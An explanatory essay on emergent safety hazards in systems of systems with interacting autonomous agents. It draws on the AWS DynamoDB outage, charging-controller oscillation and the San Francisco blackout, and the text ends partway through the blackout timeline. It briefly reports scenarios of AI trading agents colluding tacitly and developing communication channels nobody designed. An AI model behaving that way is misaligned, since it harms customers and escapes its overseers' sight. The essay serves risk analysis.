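# Safety risks in systems of systems with interacting autonomous agents

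## What a system of systems is, and what autonomous agents change

A system of systems is a set of systems that different owners run independently and that produce joint effects by interacting. Traffic in a large city is an example. Robotaxi companies operate fleets of driverless cars, the city operates the traffic signals, a utility operates the grid that powers the signals and charges the cars, and a telephone company carries the data that pass between them. Each of these is a constituent system with its own management, funding and purpose, and nobody designed the combination. Another example, made entirely of software, is a group of AI agents that several companies use to buy and sell on one trading platform.

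Systems of systems can harm people even when every constituent system does what its makers intended. Such hazards are called emergent because they arise from the interaction between systems, and an engineer who examined any one system alone would not find them. The problem is older than AI, but autonomous agents now make decisions that people or fixed programs used to make, which affects how quickly and widely things go wrong and how well anyone can predict it.

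### Independence as the test

Engineers in the 1990s used the phrase "system of systems" freely without agreeing on what it covered. Most later work starts from the definition in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), which requires the components to be independent in two ways. Operational independence means that the components can still do useful work for their own customers or operators if someone takes the whole apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually do run on their own. Separate organisations acquire them, and they continue to exist independently while they are part of the whole. Maier added these criteria because the phrase, taken literally, would include every desktop computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are also systems.

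A car fails both criteria. Its engine does nothing useful alone, and no independent manager decides whether the engine takes part in the car. Complexity does not matter for either criterion. An airliner has far more parts and suppliers than a car, but it also fails because its flight computers and landing gear serve only that aircraft's flights. Maier contrasts a guided missile, whose motor, body and sensor cannot operate usefully alone, with an air defence network, whose radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate alone. A car together with its operator, whether a human driver or a robotaxi company, does pass the test as a constituent system of road traffic.

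In his 1998 paper, Maier expressly rejects geographic distribution as a criterion, although later writers usually list it among his five characteristics, with the two kinds of independence, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour. Distance only limits how tightly engineers can couple the parts. An air defence network covering hundreds of square miles is an ordinary system if it has a single acquisition authority and a single command. Elements that are developed and commanded independently form a system of systems even if they are all on one ship. This matters for software because rival companies' agents may well run in the same data centre. Evolutionary development and emergent behaviour are easier to understand as consequences of independence. Owners join, leave and upgrade on their own schedules, so the whole is never finished, and its behaviour arises from the parts' interactions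 because no overall design determines it.

Components that can work alone duplicate one another's abilities, which costs money but lets the whole system keep working in a reduced form when some of them fail. Maier notes that air defence networks have many reduced modes of operation, down to a lone gunner with a pair of binoculars. In the International Space Station, as he described it in 1998, the components were developed independently by national space agencies but could do very little without one another, and a single Russian component had to keep the whole assembly in orbit. NASA, the integrating agency, had limited means of making sure that this component arrived on schedule, or at all.

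International standards bodies have since standardized the vocabulary. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019) defines a system of systems as a set of systems that interact to provide a capability none of them could provide alone. That definition suits a defence ministry assembling a capability on purpose, but it is a little narrow for safety. A robotaxi fleet and a power grid may provide no joint capability that anyone wanted and still together cause a blackout or a blocked road, so the broader wording "joint effects" works better here.

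### Four types, by strength of central authority

Systems of systems differ in how much control anyone has over the whole. Maier distinguished three types. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) lists a fourth, "acknowledged", between his directed and collaborative types. ISO/IEC/IEEE adopted all four.

| Type | Authority over the whole | Example |
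|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for set purposes. The constituent systems could work alone but normally follow the centre. | An air defence network protecting a region |
| Acknowledged | The whole has objectives, a manager and a budget, but the constituent systems keep their own owners, aims and funding. Changes need agreement. | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
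| Collaborative | The members share agreed purposes and cooperate more or less voluntarily. A central body may set standards but cannot compel anyone. | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central management and no agreed purpose. | The World Wide Web, or a national economy |

George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes the 2008 guide as largely out of step with current technical literature, and a project to revise the guide began in 2025. The four types have held up better, and they are useful for safety mainly because people often mistake one for another. The operator of a directed system can order a component to act against its own interest for the good of the whole. In a collaborative system, Maier argues, such an order is unlikely to work, and builders who overestimate their control will count on cooperation that does not reliably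 come. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force sets Internet standards but has no power to enforce them. Any enforcement comes from the large network operators, which can refuse to carry the traffic of those who misbehave.

City traffic lies towards the weak end of the scale. Maier classed 1990s plans for sharing traffic information and control among drivers, firms and road authorities as collaborative or virtual, because the participants would often pursue conflicting purposes. The same is true of the robotaxi city, where the electricity company cannot order a fleet operator to stop charging its cars at six in the evening. So a safety measure that costs one owner money and protects another owner's customers needs a contract, an incentive or a law behind it.

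### Loss, hazard, risk and safety

Safety engineering distinguishes hazards from losses. A loss is an outcome to avoid, such as death, injury, damage or the failure of an essential service. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst surrounding conditions. For example, a driverless car stopped in a fast lane is in a hazardous state, but nobody will be hurt unless other traffic, such as a lorry, comes along.

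The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) says that a list of losses may include aspects of the environment over which the designer or operator has little or no control. In a system of systems, much of that environment consists of other people's systems.

The vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet's cars make 20,000 trips a day, that a car stops in a fast lane once in 10,000 trips, and that one such stop in 100 ends in a collision. The fleet then has two hazardous stops a day and a collision about every 50 days. Now suppose that a second company's vehicles start using the same road, follow one another closely, and raise the chance of a collision to one stop in 20. The first fleet's cars behave as before, but they now have a collision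 about every 10 days. Their maker could measure how often they stop, but it could not learn the new risk from its own cars alone, because the chance that a stop ends in a collision also depends on the second company's vehicles.

Authorities define "safety" differently. In 1995 the engineer Nancy Leveson defined it as freedom from accidents or losses, in a passage that Ladkin quotes. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees use when they write safety requirements, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", as quoted in *Risk and Safety* by the sensor manufacturer Keyence. A product can meet the Guide 51 definition, whereas Leveson's describes an ideal to approach. But someone has to decide what risk is tolerable, and with several owners it is unclear who. The fleet operator may find a collision every fifty days tolerable and the second company may find its own record excellent,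 but neither has considered whether the ten-day figure that the two produce together is tolerable.

Neither definition includes reliability, which is the probability that a component performs its intended function for a specified time under specified conditions. A perfectly reliable component can still contribute to an accident if its intended function is wrong for the circumstances.

*Safety in systems-of-systems* (Harvey and Stanton, 2014) was an early attempt to combine this vocabulary with that of systems of systems. Harvey and Stanton identified the 75 most common words in the academic literature defining the term, derived ten key challenges from them, and illustrated the challenges with a military missile simulation involving a Hawk jet. Frequent words show what researchers write about, which may not be what injures people, and one exercise can illustrate a challenge without showing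 how common or serious it is. Still, the list brought the problem to the safety profession's attention years before companies could deploy language-model agents, and Harvey and Stanton already described the component systems as complex and autonomous.

### What an autonomous agent is

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes, chooses and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. In a driverless car, for example, the passenger supplies only an address. Sensors detect the road, software estimates where surrounding objects are and where they are heading, then selects a path, and the car steers or brakes before the cycle repeats.

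A language-model agent also works in a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes three components. The large language model, a program trained to produce text, does the planning. The harness is software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model as new text. It may also hold back certain actions until a person approves them. The scaffold connects the model to tools such as files, web access and memory. An agent repairing a faulty program might plan where to look for the fault, edit the responsible function, run the tests, see that two still fail, and plan again. Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the defining feature, so they would not count a program as an agent if it only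 passes each incoming document through a language model once and files the answer.

Autonomy in this sense differs from the independence in Maier's criteria. An insurer that runs forty agents on its own claims has a multi-agent system, meaning that the agents can affect what the others do or know. That system has one owner and one management, so by Maier's test it is a single system. Once those agents start settling invoices with the agents of a hundred repair shops, the insurer becomes a constituent of a system of systems.

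The first difference between agents and the people they replace is speed. Two purchasing clerks who misread each other's orders will exchange a few emails before one calls the other, whereas two agents can repeat the same misunderstanding many times before anyone looks. Reid and colleagues argue that a failure can then spread from one agent to the next faster than a human can step in, and that oversight gets overwhelmed if it relies on people passing problems up the line.

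A company can also start any number of agents from one specification, and they will all share any flaw in it. Human employees mostly make different mistakes at different times, so a colleague has a chance of noticing. When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a road layout that causes one car to make an error is likely to cause the same error in all of them.

The main difference from fixed automation is that nobody has fully specified how autonomous agents will behave. An engineer can read the whole timing plan of a traditional traffic signal, but a language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out its own steps. Reid and colleagues list some of the ways this goes wrong: models invent answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and react to small changes of wording. The difficulty grows when agents respond to one another, because engineers cannot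 fully predict the group's behaviour from the design of any single agent.

Autonomous agents combine familiar properties in a new way. They do things that no specification foresaw, as people do, but with the speed of fixed automation and in identical copies. Some of the controls that organisations use on people also work reasonably well on agents. Reid and colleagues mention narrow permissions, audit trails, and the rule that whoever starts a consequential action may not also approve it. Dismissal and personal liability do not carry over, because neither deters an agent.

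### How far agents already interact across organisations

As of mid-2026, few agents are designed to coordinate with each other. Reid and colleagues found such coordination rare when they consulted a selection of industry representatives, from Australia and elsewhere, at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents.

 

Most of the organisations had several agents but had not connected them. Internal agents wrote code, did research for staff or arranged calendars, and a person or a test could check the result. Firms restricted customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. When a customer-facing system had several stages, one agent typically handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding between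 them. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents and gives them parts of a task to do in parallel.

This evidence comes from conversations with a limited number of firms in a fast-moving market, and it may already understate the present position. It is also better evidence of what companies set out to build than of what their agents encounter. Agents that work for different people in one organisation can already interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase without anyone having connected them. For interactions across organisations, Reid and colleagues, who sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, point to consumers. Consumers' open-ended personal agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. No risk or compliance department has to approve an agent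 that a private person runs at home, and a company may find agents using a service it designed for human customers without having decided to deal with them.

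## What makes a risk emergent, and why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

A simple calculation shows how two safe systems can form an unsafe one. Suppose that a robotaxi company charges its cars from a neighbourhood power line and uses software to keep the load on the line at a target. Every minute, the software measures how far the load is from the target and overcorrects slightly, changing the charging rate by 1.2 times the difference. If the load is 10 megawatts too high, the software cuts charging by 12 megawatts, which leaves the load 2 megawatts too low. A minute later it adds 2.4 megawatts, which leaves the load 0.4 megawatts too high. Each deviation is a fifth the size of the previous one, so the load soon settles at the target.

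A second company then connects to the same line with identical software. Both programs measure a load 10 megawatts too high and each cuts 12, which leaves the load 14 too low. Each then adds 16.8, which leaves it 19.6 too high. The next correction leaves it 27.4 too low, and the swings keep growing until the chargers reach their physical limits or a protective device disconnects the line. Neither company has changed its software, and each could show a good record from when it was alone on the line.

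If each controller's correction factor, or gain, is k, one controller multiplies the deviation by 1 − k each minute, and n controllers acting on the same reading multiply it by 1 − nk. The deviation shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so for positive gains nk must be below 2. A gain of 1.2 works for one controller but not for two. A lower gain of 0.3 works for six controllers, where nk is 1.8, but not for seven, where it is 2.1. A test of one controller can measure k but not n, which depends on the line.

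Timing also matters. If the two programs took turns, each reading the line only after the other had acted, the load would go from 10 to −2 to 0.4, as it did with one company, even though the gains and the number of controllers would be the same as in the unstable case.

Researchers in the University of Oldenburg's *EmerCoCo* project, funded by the German Research Foundation, set out to study the growing number of autonomous controllers in local electricity grids. They are concerned that different types of controllers may counteract one another and cause oscillations and unstable states, which they treat as unintended emergence.

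### Competing definitions of emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced weak emergence in 1997. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts and from outside conditions, but one can derive it only by simulating the interactions step by step. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some starting patterns produce a "glider", a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid. The rules determine this completely, but hardly anyone could predict it from the rules alone.

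By Bedau's definition, the behaviour of the two charging controllers is not emergent, because the formula 1 − nk predicts it without simulation. The example also illustrates the computer scientist John Rushby's objection, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, that weak emergence may only reflect the weakness of current theories. Traffic jams look emergent until the model includes the fact that a fast car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake. The model then produces jams as an ordinary consequence of how cars move. Rushby suspects that the word has "more glitter than substance", although he thinks it may still be a useful way to look at failures in complicated systems.

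AMADEOS, a European research project on systems of systems that include physical machinery, adopted a definition of emergence that Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues give in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*. A phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is "of a new kind" compared with the non-relational phenomena of each part, which are the things the part has or does in isolation. A phenomenon is of a new kind if the concepts needed to explain it do not exist in the world of the isolated parts. Any other phenomenon of the whole is "resultant", such as the weight of a fleet, which is the sum of the weights of its cars. Under this definition, a hazard can still be emergent after someone finds a formula for it, and for safety purposes it would be odd if it could not.

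This definition doesn't depend on what an observer knows, so an emergent phenomenon remains emergent after someone explains it. The charging controllers seem to qualify, because explaining their behavior requires the total gain of all the controllers acting on the reading, which is not a property of any single controller. A critic could reply that one controller with a gain of 2.4 would diverge in the same way, so nothing new has appeared. The definition leaves some room for argument about what counts as a new kind.

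Kopetz and his co-authors treat the observer's knowledge separately, asking whether designers expected an emergent behaviour and whether it is beneficial or harmful. Expected, beneficial emergence is the reason for connecting systems. Design rules can prevent harmful emergence that engineers expect. The dangerous case is harmful emergence that nobody expects, and much of the engineering task is to learn enough about such behaviours to expect them. The terms "weak" and "strong" emergence can be confusing here because engineers and philosophers use them differently. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, reports a usage in which "weak" emergence is expected and "strong" emergence is unexpected. Philosophers use "strong" for properties of the whole that may not be computable from the parts at all.

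The working definition of an emergent hazard is one that arises from interaction and that no examination of a single system would reveal. This is a more modest definition than Bedau's or AMADEOS's. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines emergent systemic risk in interacting language models as a collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, cannot be observed in tests of single models, and reduces safety, reliability or accountability at the system level. The paper is conceptual and leaves validation to later experiments. This kind of definition is useful in practice in a way the others are not, because it makes clear whose tests could have found the hazard. The charging controllers clearly meet it, whatever one thinks about novelty or simulation.

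### How an emergent hazard differs from other causes

A driverless car might stop in the middle of a junction and block it for several reasons. If a camera has burnt out, the cause is a component failure, and a better camera or a spare would help. If a power cut has darkened the traffic signals and the car cannot tell who has priority, a fault in one system has spread to another. If the car has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, its designers made a mistake they could have found on their own test track.

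Now suppose two cars from different companies meet at the junction. Each company has programmed its cars to give way whenever it is unclear what another vehicle will do. The rule works well with human drivers, because eventually the human edges forward or waves, but two such cars may wait for each other indefinitely. No part has broken, no fault has spread from one car to the other, and each company's tests with human drivers would have gone smoothly. This is an emergent hazard, and replacing parts or retesting either car among human drivers would not remove it.

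The categories overlap in real accidents. Kopetz and his co-authors count cascades, such as avalanches and epidemics, among the mechanisms of emergence because many small changes of state add up to something new. An ordinary spreading fault is still worth treating separately. If a signal goes dark because it loses power, its maker could have predicted the failure from the signal's manual, and a backup battery would prevent it. The charging example had no initial fault to contain. Emergence is hardest to distinguish from a design mistake, because engineers can nearly always identify afterwards a design choice that would have prevented the problem.

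### Patterns that recur

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul argued that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and widespread. He wanted researchers to study its causes and develop tools to anticipate and diagnose it. The patterns he lists include oscillation, synchronisation, thrashing and deadlock. Rushby observes that most of Mogul's examples come from operating systems and networks and involve poor performance or unfairness, and that few are outright failures. However, the mechanisms are general, and poor performance in a power grid or a hospital can injure people.

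The charging controllers oscillate, which can happen without any of them overcorrecting, even when each agent's decision is reasonable given the information it has. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies groups of agents with nobody in charge, whose use of shared resources swings back and forth because their information about those resources is out of date. The same thing happens when drivers all leave a motorway for a side road that was empty ten minutes ago.

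Synchronisation occurs when parts that ought to act at different times start acting at the same time. Mogul used London's Millennium Bridge as a physical example. The blog post *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010) recounts that the bridge's designers understood footbridges and how crowds behave on them, but did not predict how the crowd's response to the bridge would affect the bridge. Similarly, routers in a network can drift into sending their updates all at once.

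Thrashing occurs when a system uses up its capacity on overhead and does little useful work. Kopetz and his co-authors describe an industrial plant whose sensors send alarm messages over a shared network. A sensor resends its message if it receives no acknowledgement in time, which is sensible on a quiet network. But a single serious fault can set off many alarms at once and slow the network. Acknowledgements then arrive late, so the sensors resend messages that were already on their way. The extra load slows the network further, and it can collapse just when the operators need it.

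*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this in a simulation. The server could handle 35 requests per time step, and clients normally sent 30. Client software repeated any request left unanswered for four steps. The backlog cleared after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one it grew without limit, even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was using its capacity to acknowledge repeats of requests it had already served. The paper traces such failures to cycles in which each component reacts to a shock by stabilising itself and thereby destabilises another, and calls these faults "sins of composition". It also reports that the server could avoid the collapse, with no extra capacity, by handling original requests before repeats, so the outcome depended on the order of events, as it did with the two charging programs.

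In a deadlock, programs stop because each is waiting for another. Kopetz and his co-authors give the example of a seat-reservation system in which some programs lock the payment record and then the seat record, while others lock them in the opposite order. Any number of programs can run together indefinitely if they all use the same order. When the two kinds run together, one program may hold the payment record and wait for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the payment, so neither can continue. This happens only with certain timing, so the mixture may pass many tests before it deadlocks. Deadlock puzzled engineers when computers first ran several programs at once, but computer scientists explained it fully around 1970, and students now learn several ways to prevent it.

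*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes deadlock, in which the robots are all blocked, from livelock, in which they keep reacting to one another without making progress. Two warehouse robots that repeatedly sidestep in the same direction are in a livelock. A supervisor's alarm that goes off when robots stop moving will not detect livelock.

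In December 2025 researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, extended this kind of inventory to AI agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, concentrate on emergent risks that could affect a large part of society, which Mogul had not considered. One of their two scenarios is a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents at several levels take part in managing and trading power. They identify four patterns in it:

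- Trading agents herd, which makes the market volatile.
- Agents collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement to do so.
- Agents of different designs produce chaotic market behaviour together.
- Agents develop ways of communicating that nobody designed.

Herding resembles the charging example, with prices in place of megawatts. Tacit collusion is a more interesting addition to Mogul's list because it can happen without anything looking wrong. Prices can hold steady and the power can stay on while customers overpay, so an engineer watching for swings and stoppages would see a healthy system. The study's other scenario, in which agents in social welfare end up scoring people implicitly, could be just as hard to notice. Darius and his co-authors built both scenarios from existing research on intelligent systems. The scenarios help in deciding what to look for, but they are not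 records of events in a real grid or welfare office and don't show how often such events would happen.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, one of its main databases, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The database had not broken down, but AWS's own automation had erased its address from the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory in which computers look up one another's numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

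Two kinds of program kept the entry up to date. A Planner monitored the machines that receive traffic for the database and regularly wrote a new plan listing which of them to use. Enactors put the plans into effect in the DNS. AWS ran three Enactors independently in three locations, so that the failure of one would not stop the updates. Just before midnight Pacific time, the following happened:

1. One Enactor, here called A, took a plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it to a long list of addresses. Unusual delays held it up, and it had to retry several of them.
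2. The Planner meanwhile continued to work normally and produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor, B, took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere. It then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same moment, A reached the main DynamoDB address and wrote its old plan over B's new one. The check that should have prevented this was the one A had made at the start, and its result was now out of date.
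5. B's clean-up routine deleted A's plan because it was many generations old. That plan was now the active one, so every address for the database in that region vanished with it.
6. The loss of the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand, and they had restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

Each of these rules makes sense separately. An Enactor should check that its plan is new and retry when something blocks it, and old plans should be removed. The redundancy was sensible too, but it made the accident possible, because a single Enactor would have had no other to overtake it.

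There is a good case that this was an ordinary bug. AWS attributes the outage to a "latent race condition", a defect whose result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Programmers have known about race conditions for decades. AWS owned every component and could inspect all the code, and simple repairs seem possible, such as repeating the age check at the moment of writing or preventing the clean-up routine from deleting a plan in use. Gomez (2009) raised a general form of this objection in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of seminar comments on Mogul's paper. Gomez argued that whoever writes software usually has a view of the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different in concept from building a buggy system.

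Still, testing a single Enactor could not have produced this failure, however thorough the tests, because "out of date" has meaning only if another Enactor can act in the meantime. The outage is therefore emergent under the AMADEOS and practical safety definitions. It is not emergent under Bedau's definition, because anyone can follow the six steps on paper without a simulation.

A fault can be both a bug, meaning that there is a design to correct, and emergent, meaning that the error lies in how the parts combine. CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for improper interaction between multiple correctly behaving entities and gives "emergent fault" as another name for it.

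Gomez's objection is reasonable in the case of AWS, because AWS had the view of the whole that he describes. Its automation was one system by Maier's test of independent ownership. In a true system of systems, there may be nobody with that view, before or after a failure. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes as many firms' trading programs and human traders reacted to one another. Six years later, Kopetz and his co-authors wrote that there was still no conclusive evidence about the cause. Analysts had no access to the programs' specifications and no precise record of the order of events. AWS could explain its outage minute by minute because it owned all the logs.

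A later stage of the same outage is harder to dismiss as a coding error. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. While the database was unreachable, leases expired across the region. When the database returned, the program tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". It had no established recovery procedure, and engineers eventually had to restrict incoming work and restart selected machines. Timeouts and retries are protective measures, but here they kept the system from recovering long after the original fault had gone, much as in the server simulated by Farahbakhsh and co-authors.

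A similar failure happened later that morning, when new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks therefore failed on healthy equipment. The checks removed this equipment from the directory, restored it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. This loop overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the loop by switching the safeguard off.

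### Why evidence about the parts does not carry over

The examples support a general argument about what anyone can conclude from the safety of the parts:

1. The safety of a system of systems depends on how its constituent systems behave together.
2. The maker of each constituent system has evidence that it is safe only in the environment that the maker assumed.
3. The other systems belong to that environment, and they can change it beyond what the maker assumed.
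4. So evidence that every constituent system is safe does not establish that the whole is safe.

Few people dispute that safety depends on how parts behave together. Rushby cites an example from the engineers Black and Koopman of a driverless car whose safety goal is to avoid collisions. The concept of a collision doesn't apply to the brakes, steering or accelerator individually, so their specifications won't mention it. In *Basic Concepts on Systems of Systems*, Ceccarelli, Bondavalli and colleagues (2016) make the same point about systems of systems. Safety means something different for the whole than for a single constituent system, and it can't be obtained by adding up the safety of the parts.

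A property proved for one combination of systems may not hold when another system is added. Even if engineers prove that systems A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q, all three together may lack P. System C may disturb the way A and B work together, perhaps only when C fails, while still doing everything Q requires of it. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. In a city where fleets, signals and power lines belong to different owners, there is no complete product to certify.

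Whether other systems change the environment too much depends on the case. Two robotaxi fleets that serve opposite ends of a city may never affect each other. The risk is greater where systems share a resource, respond to the same signals or receive updates on separate schedules. Ceccarelli and his co-authors note that a conventional system has fixed requirements and definite test phases, whereas in a system of systems the requirements keep changing and testing is continuous. Autonomous agents add to the difficulty because they adjust their behaviour to what the others do, so a test run among last year's agents may no longer reflect current conditions.

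Certifying each part separately is not enough to show that the whole is safe. Someone must also give a reason to believe that each system's surroundings will stay within the limits its maker assumed. This gap in the evidence does not mean that the whole is dangerous, and people combine separately tested products every day without harm.

### Whether complete contracts would close the gap

Engineers have a strong reply to this argument, which is to write those limits down and make every owner keep to them. An interface contract states what a system assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If each system's guarantees satisfy the others' assumptions, and the guarantees together rule out the hazard, then the whole is safe, and the owners can prove it from evidence about the parts. No system can then change another's environment beyond what the other's maker assumed,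 so the argument fails at its third step. Rushby accepts that researchers know how to do this on a small scale after two decades of work on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software.

The charging controllers show how well it can work. Suppose the electricity company requires the gains on the line to total less than 2 and allots 0.9 to each of the two fleets. The deviations then run 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1 and continue shrinking toward zero. Neither fleet needs to know how the other's software works or who owns it.

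The same example shows that a contract can leave out a condition it depends on. The limit of 2 holds only if the controllers act on fresh readings. If the readings are one minute old, the gains must add up to less than 1. Each fleet, with its allotted gain of 0.9, would still settle if it ran alone, but the two together would diverge even though both obeyed the contract. A complete contract would have to specify the age of the readings, who may join the line, and what each program does when its sensor fails.

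Rushby groups the possible gaps under three kinds of ignorance: not knowing which requirements people will turn out to care about in the combined system, not knowing everything each component can do, and not knowing all the ways components can interact. The smart grid in the Fraunhofer study illustrates the first kind, because a contract that guaranteed a stable supply would permit tacit collusion unless it also covered prices. The second kind includes not knowing about partial failures and features that the buyer never intended to use.

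Interactions are probably the hardest to list because many of them bypass the official interface. Kopetz and his co-authors point out that cars on a busy road influence one another mainly through their visible movements, and only secondarily through horns and indicators. They call such an influence a hidden channel when the sender is unaware of it and the designers' models omit it. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a computer network in which a message meant for everyone travelled up to a central node and then back down to all the others. When someone unplugged a cable, messages bounced back from the loose end as electrical reflections and looked like new messages on their way up. The central node sent them out again, as fast as the network could carry them. To prevent this, a contract between the parts would have had to cover the electrical behaviour of an unplugged cable.

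Contracts also work only if someone can specify what each part will do. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that machine-learned components lack specifications, which undermines the usual practice of dividing a large system into parts and reasoning about each separately. A company cannot guarantee how a language-model agent will respond to every message another company's agent might send it.

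An engineer can guarantee the behaviour of ordinary software placed around an agent. If an agent decides how fast to charge a fleet, a simple program can cap each change at 0.9 times the measured deviation, whatever the agent requests. The guarantee then covers the cap, which the engineer can specify and test. Such limits suit quantities like megawatts, speeds and payments. They are much less useful against a misleading message or a price that drifts upwards, because no single number separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Even for megawatts, each company can cap only its own agent, so somebody else has to divide the total among all the companies on the line, and divide it again when another one connects.

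## How systems come to depend on one another, and how failures spread

An interface contract can cover only the dependencies its writers know about, and systems often come to depend on one another without anyone deciding that they should. A cross-system dependency exists when one constituent system's safety depends on the state or behaviour of another. Robotaxis, for example, depend on the electricity grid because it powers the traffic signals, even if the fleet operator and the electricity company have never discussed it.

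### Kinds of dependency

Most later classifications build on *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), in which Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguish four kinds of dependency:

- Physical: one system needs a material output of another, as traffic signals need electricity.
- Cyber: one system needs information that reaches it over a network, as a driverless car may need a message from a remote operator.
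- Geographic: the systems are close enough for one local event to disable both, as when a flood reaches a telephone exchange and the pumping station next door.
- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, usually through people's decisions. If one bridge raises its toll, traffic grows on the next bridge.

Some dependencies are much easier to find than others. A physical dependency can normally be traced through a bill or a wiring plan. A dependency that comes from shared location is harder to find, because two firms whose cables run through the same trench may have no dealings with each other. A logical dependency may become visible only when people change their habits.

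Autonomous agents make two further kinds of dependence important. Systems share a resource when they draw on the same limited supply, such as road space, charging capacity or a support team's attention. Each can use up what the others need, even though none needs anything the others produce. Systems share a model or supplier when they run on the same software, AI model or cloud service. One defect can then disable them all, even if they never interact.

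Rinaldi and his co-authors also describe three ways failures combine. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes a failure in another. In an escalating failure, a problem in one system makes a separate failure in another worse or slower to repair, as when traffic jams delay an engineer on the way to a broken telephone exchange. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once for the same reason, without one causing another to fail. All three happened in San Francisco on one winter evening.

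### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

At 1:04 on a Saturday afternoon, an electric arc started a fire in the Mission substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that serves San Francisco. The engineering firm Exponent, which PG&E hired to find the direct cause, concludes in *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) that an insulating board behind a circuit breaker most likely failed where the breaker's metal arms touched it, with moisture and dirt contributing. A heater should have kept the compartment dry, but it was probably off because it was wired to turn on only when both breakers in the cell were open, and only one was. Photographs from early November, which PG&E supplied, already showed damage to the board.

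PG&E then cut power at the substation to protect firefighters, Local News Matters reported from a city hearing. PG&E counted about 130,000 customers without power at the peak (Smart Cities Dive, 2025), while Exponent puts the number affected at more than 120,000. Nearly a third of the city lost power, including many traffic signals. PG&E reconnected the last customers at 4:31 a.m. on 23 December (PG&E, 2025).

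Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, halting and then taking their turn. Sometimes the software also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution when it began its service and that they had worked well in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

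The following sequence comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments.

1. At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
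2. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
4. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
5. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.
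6. Between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, the city received the largest share of its reports about obstructing vehicles.

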